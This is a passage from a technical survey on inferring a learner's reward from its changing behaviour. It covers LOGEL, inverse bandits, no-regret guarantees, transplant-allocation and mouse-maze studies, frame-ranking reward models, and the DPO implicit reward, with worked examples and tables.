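The reviewers had also asked for more baselines. The published version added T-REX and behavioural cloning to the main robot comparison, but not a standard IRL method applied to the learner's latest attempts. One reviewer raised their score but declined to raise it further because that simple baseline might be very strong.

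In a preliminary experiment, LOGEL observed ten updates by a learner driving a simulated car onto a busier road. The learner followed adjustable rules rather than a differentiable policy.

| Feature | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerk | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Harsh slowdown | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Crash | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

Ramponi and colleagues call the two sets of weights quite similar. The crash weight is by far the largest in both, but the ratios between weights, which determine behaviour, are very different. A crash carries the same penalty as about 590 time steps of delay under the true weights, but only 24 under the recovered ones. A car trained on the recovered reward could therefore take far greater risks to save time.

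### Choosing the features

A reviewer called the weighted-sum assumption one of LOGEL's biggest weaknesses, since neither T-REX nor Jacq and colleagues' algorithm needs it. The published paper argues that the robot tests already violate the assumption, because LOGEL's features differ from the ones in the learner's reward. This answers the objection only in part, because the features still measure distance and force, which the robots' true rewards depend on.

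A weighted sum can represent complicated rewards if the features are rich enough. For Reacher, LOGEL used 26 overlapping bumps to represent how the reward varies with distance from the target. But someone has to choose the features before knowing the goal. If the learner cares about standing upright and no feature measures posture, LOGEL will attribute the updates to whatever features it has. An observer may notice a poor fit if the policy has many more parameters than features. In the two-feature example, there are two equations and two unknowns, so any update fits perfectly.

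*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* makes a similar objection and replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. It assumes that the learner updates its policy after each step by a form of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α γᵗ r ∇ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)

where r is the reward for that step. If the observer knows the learning rate and can estimate everything else, r is the only unknown. For example, if α = 0.1, γᵗ = 1, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 and the parameter changes by 0.2, the reward must be 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 4. Textbook REINFORCE uses the return from that step onward in place of r, and for such a learner this calculation would give a return instead of a reward.

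One attempt is too little data to clone a policy from. The method therefore groups consecutive attempts into bundles and clones one policy per bundle, which is why the learning rate has to be small. The paper bounds the expected squared error of a cloned policy by

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

where B is the number of attempts in a bundle, T is the number of steps in an attempt, ε limits how much the policy changes between attempts, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Larger bundles reduce the middle term, which comes from having little data, but increase the other two, which come from mixing different policies.

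With the experiment's values of γ = 0.999 and B = 15, the first term is about 56,000ε. The squared error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00002. A learner with ε that small could change the probability of an action by at most 9 percentage points over the experiment's 5,000 attempts. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for a learner whose behaviour changes substantially during the experiment.

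The method nevertheless worked in a 7 × 7 grid with a goal in the far corner. The learner's policy was a two-layer network with 16 hidden units. The table gives the average reward of agents trained on the recovered rewards, for different networks used in cloning. The learner, trained on the true reward, averaged 57.5 ± 4.2.

| Cloning network | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 2 layers, 8 units | 57.9 ± 1.2 |
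| 2 layers, 16 units | 57.8 ± 0.9 |
| 2 layers, 24 units | 57.9 ± 1.3 |
| 2 layers, 32 units | 46.9 ± 3.9 |
| 3 layers, 16 units | 52.2 ± 3.0 |
| 5 layers, 16 units | 54.9 ± 1.3 |

The observer doesn't need the learner's exact network, but a poor choice of network can reduce the reward by a fifth. The first 750 attempts were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. Estimates varied most for squares the learner rarely visited. The paper doesn't compare its method with LOGEL. A test on one small grid also can't show whether a neural-network reward would work on the robots.

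### Reconstructing the return from gradients

Another line of work reconstructs the expected return as a function of the learner's parameters, without using features. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) uses Langevin dynamics, in which a simulated point moves up the gradient with some random noise. In the long run, the point visits each setting of the parameters with a frequency proportional to exp(βJ), where J is the expected return at that setting and β is a constant. If β = 1 and the point visits one setting 2.7 times as often as another, the expected return at the first is about 1 point higher.

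The observer sees gradients only where the learner is, so it can't ask for the gradient at its own simulated point. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a version in which the observer watches many learners in turn, whose starting points come from a distribution it knows. *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) gives guarantees for a limited number of observations.

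The learner has zero probability of passing through the exact point where the observer needs a gradient. The common solution is to average the gradients from nearby points, but this converges slowly. In *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy and Snow (2026) instead write the needed gradient as a ratio of two averages that the observer can estimate from all the learner's paths, which restores the usual rate of convergence as data increases.

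These methods work while the learner is still training and don't require the task to be a Markov decision process. But the observer needs the learner's parameters or gradients, which a human learner can't supply. The result is also less general than a reward function because it gives the value of each parameter setting for one kind of learner in one environment. It doesn't identify which states or actions earned the reward, so an observer couldn't use it to train an agent with a different kind of policy.

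## Does a learner reveal more than an expert?

Whether a learner reveals more about its goal than an expert depends on how the learner explores and how much the observer knows about the way it learns. An expert who always takes the best action never shows how bad the alternatives are. A learner tries some of them, and the observer can see which ones it gives up and how soon, so its mistakes and corrections may reveal more than flawless play does. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that Stuart Russell, in the 1998 paper that introduced IRL, already asked whether one could find the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

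### Apples, bananas and shaping

Giles and Chan (2020) compared simulated learners with simulated noisy experts in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. In their simplest example, action A usually yields an apple and action B a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are switched. The observer watches two attempts, sees which fruit each one yields, and must infer which fruit the demonstrator prefers. The noisy expert knows the odds and follows the Boltzmann rule. The learner follows the same rule, but starts with estimates of zero and adjusts them according to the fruit it gets.

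Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, β is 1, and after one try the learner values an action at whatever it yielded. The learner's first choice is random and reveals nothing. It then repeats the action 73% of the time if it liked the fruit and 27% of the time if it did not. These figures are the same for every ε, because the observer knows which fruit the learner is reacting to. The expert picks the action that usually yields its favourite 88% of the time when ε is 0, but only 60% of the time when ε is 0.4. When ε is 0.5, the choice makes no difference to the outcome, so the expert chooses at random. The learner therefore reveals more than the expert only when actions are unreliable.

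To draw such inferences in longer tasks, the observer keeps a list of candidate rewards. For each candidate, it runs a copy of the learner through the recorded attempts, fills in the rewards the copy would have received, and calculates how likely the learner's next attempt would be under that candidate. The observer then assigns more probability to the candidates that predict the attempts well.

Giles and Chan applied this method to a task with four candidate rewards that differed only by shaping. An expert behaves identically under all four, so the observer learned nothing from 500 expert attempts. After watching a learner with β = 5, the observer became almost certain of the true reward.

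This is consistent with the earlier result that shaping leaves no trace in a record of soft policy improvements, because that result assumes a learner that knows the value of every action under its old policy. This learner knows only about actions it has tried. If shaping adds 3 to the value of every action in a state, the first action the learner tries there looks 3 points better than the untried ones, so the learner tends to repeat it. Wiewiora's result on initial values implies that an unshaped learner whose estimates started at −3 would behave the same way. The observer can therefore detect the shaping only if it knows the learner's initial estimates.

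The results in less contrived tasks were mixed. In a 5 × 5 grid with a hole, two rewarded squares and 25 candidate rewards, a Q-learning learner could reveal more than the noisy expert when β was 2, but the expert revealed more when β was 10. In small random tasks, a single attempt by the learner revealed less than one by the expert, but the learner revealed more in total over 200 attempts and was usually ahead within 30. Giles and Chan explain that the expert keeps demonstrating much the same near-optimal behaviour, while the learner reacts to many different outcomes.

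Other departures from perfect play, besides learning, can also help an observer. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that some kinds of biased behaviour revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did in all three environments it studied. For example, short-sighted behaviour can differ between two rewards that lead to the same rational behaviour. However, the observer had to model the bias correctly to benefit.

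### The cost of modelling the learning wrongly

Giles and Chan measured what happens when the observer has the wrong model. In the grid, the observer initially gave the true reward a probability of 4%, the same as each of the other candidates. After it watched 181 attempts by a Q-learning learner that it mistook for a noisy expert, the probability was still barely above 4%. Mistaking a noisy expert for a learner was just as bad.

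Getting the details of the learning wrong did less harm. Giles and Chan varied a parameter λ that controls how much the learner relies on the rewards it collected in the rest of an attempt (λ = 1) rather than its own estimate of the next state's value (λ = 0). When the true value was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value between 0 and 0.8. That is five times the starting probability, though the observer can still believe that the true reward is probably one of the others.

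An observer that ignored learning did worst on the earliest attempts and improved as the learner's behaviour stabilised. Giles and Chan think this justifies letting people practise before recording their demonstrations. But learners make their mistakes during practice, so leaving it out discards evidence that an observer with a good model of learning could have used.

All these tests were simulations in which the observer knew β and had a list of at most 25 candidate rewards that included the true one. A person's learning rule is unknown, and a list of candidate goals may leave out the right one.

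### How soon a learner gives up

Guo and colleagues also study an observer who watches someone play slot machines, or arms, without seeing the payouts. They call this the inverse bandit problem, and they try to estimate each arm's true average payout, not the learner's beliefs about it.

Their method relies on knowing when the learner's algorithm gives up on an arm. Successive elimination, a standard algorithm, plays every remaining arm once per cycle. It drops an arm when its average payout falls at least 2C below the best average, where

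C = √(2 ln T / n)

T is the total number of rounds, and n is the number of cycles so far. C shrinks as n grows, so the learner drops arms that are far behind sooner than close rivals. When it drops an arm, the gap between that arm and the best one must be about 2C. If T is 10,000 and payouts lie between 0 and 1, an arm dropped after 100 cycles is about 0.86 behind the best one, and an arm dropped after 400 cycles is about 0.43 behind.

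A similar calculation works for the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which always plays the arm with the highest sum of average payout and a bonus for uncertainty. When the learner switches from a poor arm back to its favourite, the two arms' sums must be nearly equal, so the gap in average payout is close to the difference between their bonuses. The bonuses depend only on how often the learner has played each arm. An observer who doesn't know the constants in the bonuses can still recover the gaps up to a common scale, and might learn that one arm is twice as far behind the favourite as another.

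Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for every learner and every observer. For an arm that the learner plays n times on average, there are two possible sets of payouts such that, under at least one of them, the observer's expected error is at least

(1/16) · min(1/√n, 1)

Even someone who saw every payout would need many plays to estimate an average. The observer sees less and so needs at least as many. The methods for successive elimination and UCB come within a logarithmic factor of this minimum.

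The limit puts the observer's interests in conflict with the learner's. With two arms, each play of the worse one adds the gap Δ to the learner's regret, so a learner with regret R has played it R/Δ times, and the observer's smallest achievable error is proportional to √(Δ/R). Halving that error requires four times the regret. Over T rounds, an efficient learner plays the worse arm a number of times proportional to ln T, so watching it for a million rounds instead of a thousand only doubles that number and cuts the error by 29%. Petriconi and colleagues note that the error can fall as a power of T only if the learner explores more than an efficient learner would.

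A good learner makes its worst mistakes least often, which weakens the idea that mistakes show what to avoid. An arm that is twice as far behind the best one gets about a quarter as many plays, so the error in its estimated payout is about twice as large. Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with four arms. In another test, a UCB learner searched for the best of 20 battery-charging protocols in a simulation built partly on real battery data. The observer's estimates of battery life improved during the search for the three protocols shown.

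Some learners explore a great deal but reveal only which option they prefer. Suppose an explore-then-commit learner plays two arms at random for the first 100 of 1,000 rounds, then plays the one with the better average for the other 900. If it settles on the right arm, its choices look the same whether the other arm pays a little less or nothing at all. Over T rounds, such a learner's average regret still approaches zero as T grows if its random phase lasts about T^(2/3) rounds. Exploration helps an observer only when what the learner finds affects what it tries next, and here the payouts have no influence on the random phase.

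### Poor learners that are easy to read

The learners that play best do not always reveal the most about their goals. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot helping a person who is still finding out what they like. The person picks an arm, the robot may pull a different one, and only the person sees the payout.

One simple human strategy is to stay with an arm after a win and switch at random after a loss. On its own, this strategy never settles on the best arm, so its regret keeps growing in proportion to time. But if every pull is either a win or a loss, the robot can infer from the person's next choice whether the last pull won. It can then play as well as if it had seen the results itself. In simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds, this strategy with the robot's help had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the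 best unassisted strategy.

Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that only watched. After five choices, they measured the logarithm of the probability density that the observer assigned to the true payouts. A value of 0 means the observer did no better than before it started watching.

| Demonstrator | Correct model | Treated as a noisy expert |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
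| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Usually greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Noisy expert | 1.55 | 1.55 |

The Gittins index is a near-optimal strategy with little randomness. Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best, performs well but revealed almost nothing in five choices. The noisy expert, who knew the payouts from the start, revealed more than any of the learners. Five choices leave a learner little time to make and correct mistakes, so the result might differ in a longer game. Still, the comparison shows that an observer can learn less from a learner than from an expert, even with a correct model. In three of the five cases, an observer with the wrong model ended up worse off than before it started watching.

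### What can be guaranteed?

Most of these results depend on knowing the learner's algorithm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that the learner either is no-regret or applies the Boltzmann rule to estimates that converge on the truth. The learner acts for T steps, and the observer must estimate the reward at every step.

A no-regret learner's regret after T steps is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. If there are several states, regret is how much less the learner earns than the best policy would have earned if followed from the start, since an early action can change every later state.

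For the Boltzmann learner, f limits the total error in its estimates. If R̂ₜ is its estimate at step t and R is the true reward, then

Σₜ maxₐ |R̂ₜ(a) − R(a)| ≤ f(T)

where f grows no faster than some power of T below 1. With several states, estimates of action values take the place of estimates of reward, and the condition applies separately to each state the learner visits.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the observer's error in three ways. The first, best-response distance, is the reward lost by taking the action that looks best under the estimated rewards. The second is the KL divergence between the Boltzmann policies that the estimated and true rewards produce. The third is the largest error in the reward of any action. They also use the root of the summed squared errors, with much the same results. They sum each measure over the T steps, and the observer succeeds if the total grows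 more slowly than T.

Suppose three actions have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the observer estimates them as 1, 0 and 0.9. The best-response distance is 0, because the observer correctly identifies the first action as the best. The largest error is 0.9, and the KL divergence with β = 1 is 0.21. If the first action became unavailable, an agent relying on this estimate would choose the third, which is the worst.

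The table shows which guarantees Abdel Sadek and colleagues found possible. The entries are the same for one state and for several.

| Learner | Best response | Boltzmann policy | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Boltzmann | Open | Open | Possible |

When there is a single state, the guarantee on the largest error also gives weaker guarantees on the two measures whose entries are open, at least when the learner has tried every action. If no estimated reward is wrong by more than e, the action that looks best is at most 2e worse than the true best, and the KL divergence is at most 2βe. The sharper bound that Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture for the KL divergence remains open. It grows like β√(KT) for K actions and doesn't get worse when the learner takes some actions very rarely.

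### Copying the last action

For a no-regret learner with a single state, the observer can find good actions with a simple strategy. It guesses on the first step, then at each later step assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's most recent action and 0 to every other action.

The proof takes a few lines. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let dₜ be the amount by which the learner's action at step t falls short of the best one. The observer's first guess falls short by at most 1. At every later step t, the observer's favourite is the learner's previous action, which falls short by dₜ₋₁. The total is therefore at most

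1 + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_{T−1} ≤ 1 + f(T)

because the learner's shortfalls add up to its regret, and its regret is at most f(T).

Suppose action A is worth 1, action B is worth 0, and the learner plays B, B, A, B and then A for the rest of the run. Its regret is 3. An observer that starts by guessing B is wrong at steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, so its total error is 4.

With several states, the observer remembers the learner's last action in each one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states, and write that the same proof applies. But the proof doesn't cover actions that the learner can't undo. For example, suppose a learner must choose between two one-way doors, one leading to a room that gives 1 point per step and the other to a room that gives none. A learner that enters the first room at once has no regret. If the observer's first guess is the other door,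 an agent following the observer's guesses would be stuck in the wrong room and lose about 100 points in 100 steps, while the bound for these three states allows a loss of only 3. The guarantee for several states therefore needs a further assumption, such as early mistakes being reversible.

### A learner that never changes

The impossible entries in the table follow from the case of a learner that always plays the first of two actions. It has no regret whether the rewards are (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). The observer sees the same record in both cases, so it has to give the same estimates.

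These two rewards differ by 0.5 on each action, so at every step the observer's largest error under one reward plus its largest error under the other is at least 0.5. Over T steps the two totals add up to at least 0.5T, so at least one of them is 0.25T or more. Therefore, no observer can guarantee an average error below 0.25 per step, however long it watches. The same argument rules out a guarantee on the KL divergence, because with β = 1 the Boltzmann policy takes the first action 73% of the time under one reward and 50% of the time under the other.

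The no-regret assumption includes experts, because an expert is a learner that acts optimally from the first step. A guarantee that covers every no-regret learner therefore can't be stronger than one for experts. Assuming that the record came from learning doesn't strengthen the guarantee unless the observer also assumes something about how the learner explores.

Knowing part of the reward can make up for this. In an online auction, the observer knows the rules, so it can work out what any other bid would have won and cost. The main unknown is how much the item is worth to the bidder. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) showed how to infer such values by assuming that bidders have no regret, whereas earlier work assumed that they were already in equilibrium.

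*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) treats both the bidder's value and its regret as unknown, and looks for every combination of the two that fits the bids. Suppose that bidding higher throughout would have won a bidder an extra 10% of the auctions, at an additional cost of 0.30 per auction. If the item is worth v to the bidder, it would have gained 0.1v − 0.30 per auction, which can't be more than its average regret, r. Suppose also that bidding lower would have lost it 10% of the auctions and saved 0.20 per auction, so 0.20 − 0.1v can't be more than r either. Then v lies between 2 and 3 if the bidder has no regret, and between 1.5 and 3.5 if its regret is 0.05 per auction.

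### Counting a Boltzmann learner's mistakes

A Boltzmann learner never stops making mistakes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues recover its reward from their frequencies with what they call the averaging strategy. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action so far and finds the reward for which those frequencies would be the Boltzmann policy. If pₜ(a) is the frequency of action a before step t, the estimate is

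Rₜ(a) = (1/β) · [ln pₜ(a) − average of ln pₜ over all actions]

plus an arbitrary constant that is the same for every action. With two actions, the estimated gap between them is ln(p₁/p₂)/β.

Once the learner has tried all K actions, the largest error at step t is, with probability at least 1 − ε, no more than

(2/βκ) · √(2 ln(2K(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)) + (1/κ) · f(t − 1)/(t − 1)

where κ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the observed frequencies or in the true Boltzmann policy. The first part is sampling error, which comes from estimating probabilities by counting. The second part comes from the learner's own errors about the reward. If f(t) = √t and κ doesn't shrink, both parts go to zero, and the sampling error is the larger of the two in the long run. With several states, the observer counts separately in each one and estimates action values, and the total gives less weight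 to states that the learner has rarely visited.

The factor 1/κ can be very large. If two rewards differ by 1 and β is 10, it is at least 22,000, because late in learning the learner takes the worse action only about once every 22,000 steps. Until the learner has taken that action at least once, applying the formula would mean taking the logarithm of zero.

Now suppose that there are two actions, the true gap is 1 and β is 1. A learner that knows the rewards takes the better action 73.1% of the time. This learner chooses at random for 20 of its 100 steps and behaves as if it knew the rewards for the other 80. The expected frequency of the better action is

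0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.731 = 0.685

and the estimated gap at that frequency is ln(0.685/0.315) = 0.78. If the run were 1,000 steps long, with the same 20 random ones, the estimate would be 0.98.

The formal guarantee is much looser than this. With ε = 0.05, it allows an error of about 3.2 from sampling and 0.4 from the learner's own errors. By comparison, an estimated gap of 0.78 puts each action's reward off by only 0.11. The sampling part takes about 180,000 steps to fall below 0.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report no experiments, so there are no measurements of how the strategy performs on a real learning algorithm.

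The strategy uses only the counts of the actions, so it gives the same estimate whether the 20 random steps came at the beginning, at the end or scattered through the run. An observer that knew they came first could leave them out and get an expected estimate of about 1. It would be hard to discover from the record alone that they came first, because the learner would take the better action about 32 times in the first 50 steps and 37 times in the last 50, a difference that often arises by chance.

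Learning therefore only adds error to this observer's estimate. The observer gets its information from the mistakes the learner still makes after it has learned. A noisy expert with the same β would make those mistakes from the first step, so the estimate would be about 1 instead of 0.78.

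## Has it worked on people, animals, robots and language models?

Most of the learners described so far were simulated, with fixed goals that researchers had written down, so the observer's answer was easy to check. People and animals can change their goals while they learn, and nobody can look up their true reward afterwards. Researchers studying real behaviour have therefore had to choose what to hold fixed. Some treat the goal as constant and let the learner's knowledge change, and others do the opposite.

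The papers that introduced T-REX, LOGEL and the inversion of soft policy improvements contain no direct test on people. Such a test would record people from their first attempt at a task whose goal the researchers know, then check whether an observer could recover that goal. Brown and colleagues used recordings of novice Atari players, but ranked the recordings by score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the problem to grow more pressing as AI assistants become more personal, but their results are theoretical.

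### Matching livers to patients

The best-known attempt to follow changing human decisions concerns liver transplants in the United States. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) treats each donated liver as a separate choice among the patients on the waiting list. In its model, doctors have a belief about how much each feature of a patient and an organ contributes to a good result. They draw one set of weights from this belief, use it to score every patient and choose by the softmax rule. They then update their belief based on the outcome. The true weights are fixed, so the doctors' goal stays the same while their knowledge changes.

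Hüyük and colleagues offer two ways to fit the model. Bayesian ICB assumes that the doctors update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and estimates both the beliefs and the true weights. A looser version assumes only that the weights drift gradually, and doesn't estimate the true weights.

They used the looser version on the real records of patients who registered between 1995 and 2020. From 308,912 patients, they kept 31,059 adults who had received a transplant and had complete data, and sampled 2,500 donated livers. For each liver, the model had to explain why that liver went to its recipient and not to two other patients from the waiting list. It could use eight features, including three blood measurements: creatinine (which reflects kidney function), INR (how slowly blood clots) and bilirubin (a pigment that the liver normally removes).

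INR and creatinine were among the least important features in 2000 and gained a lot of weight over the following years. This fits the history, because in 2002 the transplant system introduced the MELD score, which measures the severity of liver disease and depends most heavily on INR and creatinine. Their weights fell towards the end of the decade, when more patients were getting priority through exceptions to the score, and rose again after a 2015 cap on exceptions. The model had no information about any of these events.

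The result shows that the method can detect a change in behaviour, but it doesn't show what the doctors wanted or learned. MELD was part of an allocation policy, so doctors may have given INR more weight because the rules had changed, and not because they had discovered that it mattered. The looser version would fit both cases in the same way, since it has one set of drifting weights and no fixed goal to compare them with. In a simulation, Hüyük and colleagues had doctors switch overnight from waiting time to a MELD-based rule and later switch back. The method tracked both switches, although nobody in the simulation had learned anything. (Its error was 0.308, practically the same as the 0.310 of a method that searches for sudden changes.)

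The choice of features is another weakness. Hüyük and colleagues write that waiting time was the dominant factor before MELD, but it isn't one of the eight features in their analysis of the real records. The analysis also leaves out patients' survival, because they thought including it would require strong assumptions about how outcomes affect doctors' beliefs. They don't claim that the method identifies anyone's real intentions. They also warn against looking for trends first and explaining them later, but they seem to do this themselves when they explain why bilirubin, which is also part of the MELD score, gained no weight until 2008.

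### A test with known weights

Hüyük and colleagues checked the accuracy of the recovered goal by combining the real patients' features with simulated doctors. They took the true weights from a regression on how long patients survived after a transplant. The table gives the average error in the estimated weights over five runs for four of the seven kinds of simulated doctor.

| Method | Knows the weights | Learns by Bayes' rule | Learns steadily | Learns, then regresses |
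|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| Standard Bayesian IRL | 0.252 | 0.224 | 0.266 | 0.251 |
| Soft policy improvement | 0.231 | 0.206 | 0.266 | 0.250 |
| T-REX, time order | 1.482 | 1.463 | 1.428 | 1.438 |
| Bayesian ICB | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.225 | 0.246 |

Modelling the doctors' learning helped most when the model was accurate. Bayesian ICB had a third less error than standard IRL for the doctor who learned by Bayes' rule, but almost the same error for the doctor who regressed. The method of Jacq and colleagues did about as well as standard IRL. It assumes soft policy improvement, which for separate decisions like these amounts to assuming that choices become less random over time, and this describes most of these doctors poorly.

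T-REX did three times worse than giving every feature the same weight. Suppose a doctor wrongly gives a liver to a patient who would gain four years from it instead of one who would gain five. Later, the doctor rightly chooses a patient who would gain two years over another who would gain only one. The doctor has improved, but T-REX ranks the second choice higher because it came later, so it tries to fit a reward that values two years above four. This problem mostly doesn't arise with a simulated robot that starts every attempt in the same position, but a doctor never gets the same decision twice, and neither do people in most jobs.

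### Mice in a maze

Most research on animals lets the goal change and assumes that the animal knows its surroundings. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) analysed an earlier experiment in which two groups of ten mice explored a dark maze with 127 locations for seven hours. The experimenters had limited one group's water and put a water port at one dead end. The other group had plenty to drink and no access to the port. Each mouse made more than 100 trips into the maze.

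Their method, DIRL, assumes that a mouse's reward at location s after t seconds is

rₜ(s) = w₁(t)u₁(s) + w₂(t)u₂(s) + …

Each u is a goal map that assigns a reward to every location, and each w is the current weight on that map. The weights change gradually during a trip. The mouse chooses actions by the softmax rule. The action values include an entropy bonus, and calculating them assumes that the mouse knows where every turn leads.

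Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to 80% of about 200 similar trips from each group. For the thirsty mice, two maps were enough to predict the remaining trips well. One had a high reward at the water port, and the other had a high reward at the entrance to the maze, which led to the home cage. The water port was more rewarding at first, but the entrance overtook it after about six seconds. One of the other mice's two maps also rewarded going home. The second rewarded many locations across the maze and penalised staying at home, so Ashwood and colleagues called it an "explore" map. For both groups, DIRL predicted the remaining trips much better than two IRL methods with a fixed reward.

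These mice provide a better check than the doctors because the experimenters knew that one group was thirsty. The inferred reward at the port was high for that group and no higher than average for the other. But the thirsty mice were no longer beginners in the trips analyzed, because Ashwood and colleagues had selected similar trips with a clustering algorithm, which removed roughly the first 25 from each mouse. They considered this an advantage because "our focus is not on characterizing learning".

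An observer of a learner would want to explain those early trips. A thirsty mouse that hasn't yet found the port may turn away one junction before it. A model that assumes the mouse knows the maze would infer from this that the mouse doesn't want water.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) also uses this maze data, but models each mouse as switching abruptly between intentions, labelled "thirsty" and "tired" for one group and "exploring" and "tired" for the other. The two models infer largely the same goals but differ on how the mice moved from one to another. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), Ke, Wu and colleagues let both the policy and the reward depend on what the animal did earlier, which improved the fit to real animal behaviour. An animal's history can affect its behaviour because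 it has learned something, but also because it has just visited a place and has no reason to go back.

Brain recordings offer a partial check when nobody knows the goal. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of mice in an open arena with no explicit rewards, and compared them with the animals' levels of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries signals about reward. The correlation was around 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and these mice were not learning a task either.

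### Mice that are still learning

Jha, Shi and colleagues come closer to the problem in an October 2026 preprint, *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*. They applied IRL to mice learning a maze with cues, and inferred how the animals' internal rewards changed with experience. The model predicted actions that were not used to fit it, and could generate long stretches of behaviour that resembled the animals' own.

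A model can predict behavior well and still be wrong about whether the goal changed. Imagine a mouse that wants water from the first day but takes a week to learn which cue leads to it. If only the reward can change in the model, that week will be interpreted as a growing interest in the cue. A real change of interest would be mistaken for a discovery if the model allowed only knowledge to change. Letting both change would avoid these errors, but the observer would then need other evidence to tell them apart, such as a test of what the mouse knows when it isn't thirsty.

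Observers who treat the goal as fixed need a realistic model of how animals learn. In *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, the experimenters choose what to reward, and the unknown is the rule by which each mouse improves. Simple policy-gradient rules consistently fitted the mice better than similarly simple temporal-difference rules, the family that includes Q-learning. This gives some support to LOGEL, which assumes that the learner follows a gradient. However, the mice differed widely from one another, departed markedly from standard reinforcement learning models, and learned at rates that changed over time. An observer who assumed one textbook rule for every mouse would therefore be wrong about many of them. The paper also shows that the two families can produce the same policies in this task, so the observer has to watch how the policy changes to tell them apart.

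### Progress within one attempt

T-REX with time order compares one attempt with a later one. Several recent reward models for robots instead use the order of frames within a single attempt, treating later frames as closer to the goal. *Rank2Reward* (2024) takes pairs of frames from the same expert recording and trains a network to rank them by time, much as T-REX ranks pairs of clips. The video's frame order provides the labels, and the method doesn't need to know the expert's actions. A new agent may reach unfamiliar states that the network wrongly scores as progress, so Rank2Reward combines the score with a form of adversarial imitation, which, like GAIL, rewards behaviour that resembles the expert's.

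*TimeRewarder* (2025) predicts both the order of two frames and the time between them. Its network stays fixed while an agent practises, and the reward for each step is the predicted time between consecutive frames. The paper tests this on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. It also describes two other variants, PROGRESSOR and VIP. PROGRESSOR estimates where a frame lies between the first image and the goal image, and VIP learns a value for each frame given an image of the goal.

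Predicting time makes the reward depend on the demonstrator's pace. If an expert takes two seconds to reach a cup and six seconds to grip it, gripping counts as three times as much progress as reaching. A model that only ranks frames has no such information about how much progress each stage represents.

In the corridor, an ideal model of this kind, trained on the straight run, would give +1 for each step forward and −1 for each step back. This works like reward shaping, with predicted progress as the potential. Without discounting, the straight run and the wandering run both total 4 points, so the reward indicates which way to go but gives the faster run no advantage.

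The demonstrator can be slow, but it has to succeed. The wandering run would still teach the network that square 3 usually comes after square 2, and that square 5 comes last. But if a beginner walks from square 1 to square 3, turns round and gives up back at square 1, then square 1 comes later in half of the comparisons between those two squares. If the beginner then waits there, square 1 will come later in most of the comparisons, and the network will learn that progress means going back to the start.

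The same problem arises when a learner reaches its goal and then goes home. A thirsty mouse that runs to the water port and returns by the same route passes each junction once before drinking and once after. The order of the frames would therefore not lead the network to assign the port a higher value than the junctions, even though DIRL found the port easily in such trips.

Methods that rank whole attempts can learn from failures, as long as the later failures are better than the earlier ones. Models that rank frames within an attempt need successful demonstrations, as Robometer does for its progress labels. These models can help a robot learn from an expert's video, but that isn't evidence that an observer could work out what a beginner was trying to do.

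### The reward implied by two language models

With a language model, the observer can sometimes read the policy directly. With checkpoints from before and after some training, the observer can compare the probabilities they give any answer. One way to turn these probabilities into a reward comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of answers that people have compared.

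DPO starts from a common training objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

E[r(x,y)] − c · KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and c sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is

π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/c) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

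r(x,y) = c · ln[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] + c · ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the observer compares two answers. The remaining term, the implicit reward, is a scaled logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one.

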